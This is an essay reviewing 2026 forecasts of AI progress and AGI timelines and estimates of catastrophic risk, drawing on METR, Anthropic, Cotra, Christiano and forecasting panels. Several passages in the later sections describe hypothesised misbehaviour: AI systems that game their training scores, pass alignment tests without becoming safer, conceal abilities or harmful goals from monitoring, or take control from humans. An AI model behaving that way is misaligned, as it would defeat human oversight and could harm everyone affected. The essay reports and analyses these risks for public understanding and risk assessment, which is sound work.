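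In January 2026 Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't. She scored these predictions in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). The milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI had finished a *Pokémon* game in about 50 hours, roughly what a ten-year-old might need. But it was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which takes months of dealing with caterers, photographers and relatives. Cotra thought she would have heard of such a wedding. She warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier than average for AI.

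AI now does enough of the work inside laboratories to speed up its own development. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace and tentatively attributed 80% of the increase to AI. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research.

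The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would, within the next year, cause the slowdown MacAskill had worried about.

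### The superforecasters' low numbers

In 2022 the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI", defined by four tests, to arrive in 2060. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a programmer two days is beyond the level of the programming interviews in those tests, and models that disprove conjectures can answer the expert questions. Nobody has announced a system that passes all four, but 2060 now looks much too late.

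The superforecasters' 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030 is harder to judge, because four years remain and he has not done so. Their weakest reason so far for expecting a later date is that the scaling laws might fail, since Alexander finds the laws have mostly held. They also said the last part of the problem might be the hardest. Cotra's wedding fits that view, and nothing has yet refuted it.

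More recent forecasts from such panels are still much slower than those of the AI companies. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Because of that assumption, a superforecaster who answered 2047 but saw only a 70% chance of it happening this century would be giving a 35% chance by 2047.

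Even so, superforecasters have probably shortened their forecasts a lot. After the 2022 tournament, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%. The definition of AGI they used then was more demanding than the 2026 milestone, which leaves out physical work, so some of the difference between the forecasts comes from the wording.

### The shorter forecasts, and when they lengthened

The best-documented short forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its main milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

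| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century |
| Superforecasters, same panel | April–May 2026 | Same | Median 2047, if this century |
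| Metaculus, weak question | July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, strong question | July 2026 | One system passes a harder list, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

Legg called his 65% estimate provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His date is closer to the 2026 panel's than it looks, because the two forecasts are for different milestones. "Minimal AGI" means, roughly, an AI that can do the thinking an ordinary person can do. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat excellent professionals in every office job, so it won't be reached until AI can do that in the most difficult one.

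An August update from the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly and included a simple method that shows what they depend on. It starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every D months, then

months to automated coder = D × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With these values, uplift would reach 20 after about 21 months (5 × log₂(19)), in May 2028.

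The present uplift is hard to establish. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 on average in an April survey, but they may overrate their company's tools. Kokotajlo used 2. Using 4 instead moves his date to September 2027, and using 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave dates close to his. He took this as a reason for more confidence, though the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods.

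These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Laws or voluntary pauses would make the real dates later. Brendan Halstead, the third author on the August update, also thought the model's forecast was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he reduced to 60%.

The group has both lengthened and shortened its forecasts. Lifland's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. That July he moved it to 2033, after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. By November it was 2035. He brought it forward by about a year and a half in spring 2026, but it was still later than in December 2024. These changes in both directions suggest that he was responding to evidence rather than following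 a mood, though their size also shows that any one of his dates should count for little.

The group graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By August 2026, events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Its worst quantitative miss was how prominent AI would be among public concerns, and it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. In November, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interpreted METR's study of Anthropic as showing that research acceleration was several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may therefore be too fast on some measures and too slow on others.

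### Whether catastrophe is near

Fast progress could bring AGI sooner, but it doesn't show that AGI would be dangerous. In the calculation that safety advocates used in 2022, fast progress raises the chance that AGI arrives by a given year but doesn't change the chance that everyone dies if it does. Evidence about the chance that everyone dies has to come from how AI systems behave and how well people can control them.

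In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment in its models at "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic reasons that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and very unlikely to have undetected, severely harmful goals that show up everywhere. If a model misbehaved in particular situations, Anthropic expects monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe.

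In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

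The pace of progress does affect the danger here. If the July models were safe mostly because their capabilities were limited, each improvement weakens that reason, and something else has to replace it. METR took a similar view of automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

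Paul Christiano gave a much more alarming estimate in November. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a Toronto lecture quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and thought the outcome would be terrible even if they didn't.

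Christiano put numbers on this a few days later, speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He thought the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. At that speed, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these two figures imply that he sees a more than 30% chance that a superintelligence built at that speed would take over. Over three years, he put the risk of takeover near 50% if the laboratories take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

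His main reason is that training rewards models for scoring well, which is not quite the same as helping people, and models are learning to game the scoring (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*). He also thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He said of the laboratories' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wants the laboratories to secure their models and research secrets first, because otherwise a rival such as China could steal these and make it much harder for anyone to slow down.

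METR was judging models that existed in July, while Christiano was talking about models that companies might build in the following year. Someone could therefore accept both views and conclude that the danger is small today and will grow quickly.

Other forecasters disagree with Christiano more directly. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that humanity had a 0.5% chance of irrecoverably losing control of AI that year, a twentieth of Christiano's figure for the year after November. Some of the gap may come from what happened in between, but in August she declined to raise her estimates for extreme events just because easier milestones had arrived early. Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The 168 people who answered had little incentive to give a higher number, since nobody would be left to reward a correct prediction of extinction.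 The question also leaves out takeovers that people survive. Still, anyone who treats Metaculus as good evidence that AGI is close should explain why its low estimate of extinction doesn't deserve similar weight.

People who expect AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology*, can accept the results in mathematics and programming and still doubt that a catastrophe is near. So can the experts on the 2026 panel. If AI cannot do the hardest office jobs until 2050, it may also lack abilities it would need to take control from humans.

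### What remains of the charge of speculation

Forecasters who extrapolated from compute expected rapid progress and got it, and the most careful of their models erred mainly by underestimating it. Critics in 2023 and 2024 often treated advanced AI as a fantasy or a very distant prospect, and that part of their criticism was wrong. Häggström had warned against treating uncertainty as a reason to assume that AGI was far away, and Alexander thinks many of Cotra's critics made that mistake.

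The complaint about definitions has held up better. By September 2026, people were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said it had, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed with Huang, using criteria the consultancy wrote in 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) had tried to settle the matter by scoring models on a range of human mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Nobody has to accept that scale, so people can still disagree about whether a model is AGI even when they agree about everything it does.

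Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to numerical estimates of catastrophe, that there is no set of similar past cases, also still applies to Christiano's 10% as much as it did to Carlsmith's estimates. Cotra, who has spent years making such forecasts, concedes much of this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". Companies publish results from alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to pass the tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months, which counts against confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

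In 2023, Narayanan, Lazar and Howard asked why company heads who feared extinction did not stop. Cotra writes that after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to work on safety. This fell short of shutting down their data centres, which the three critics had said sincere believers would do. But a company gives something up when it accepts a delay, so the slowdown is better evidence of concern than a signature was.
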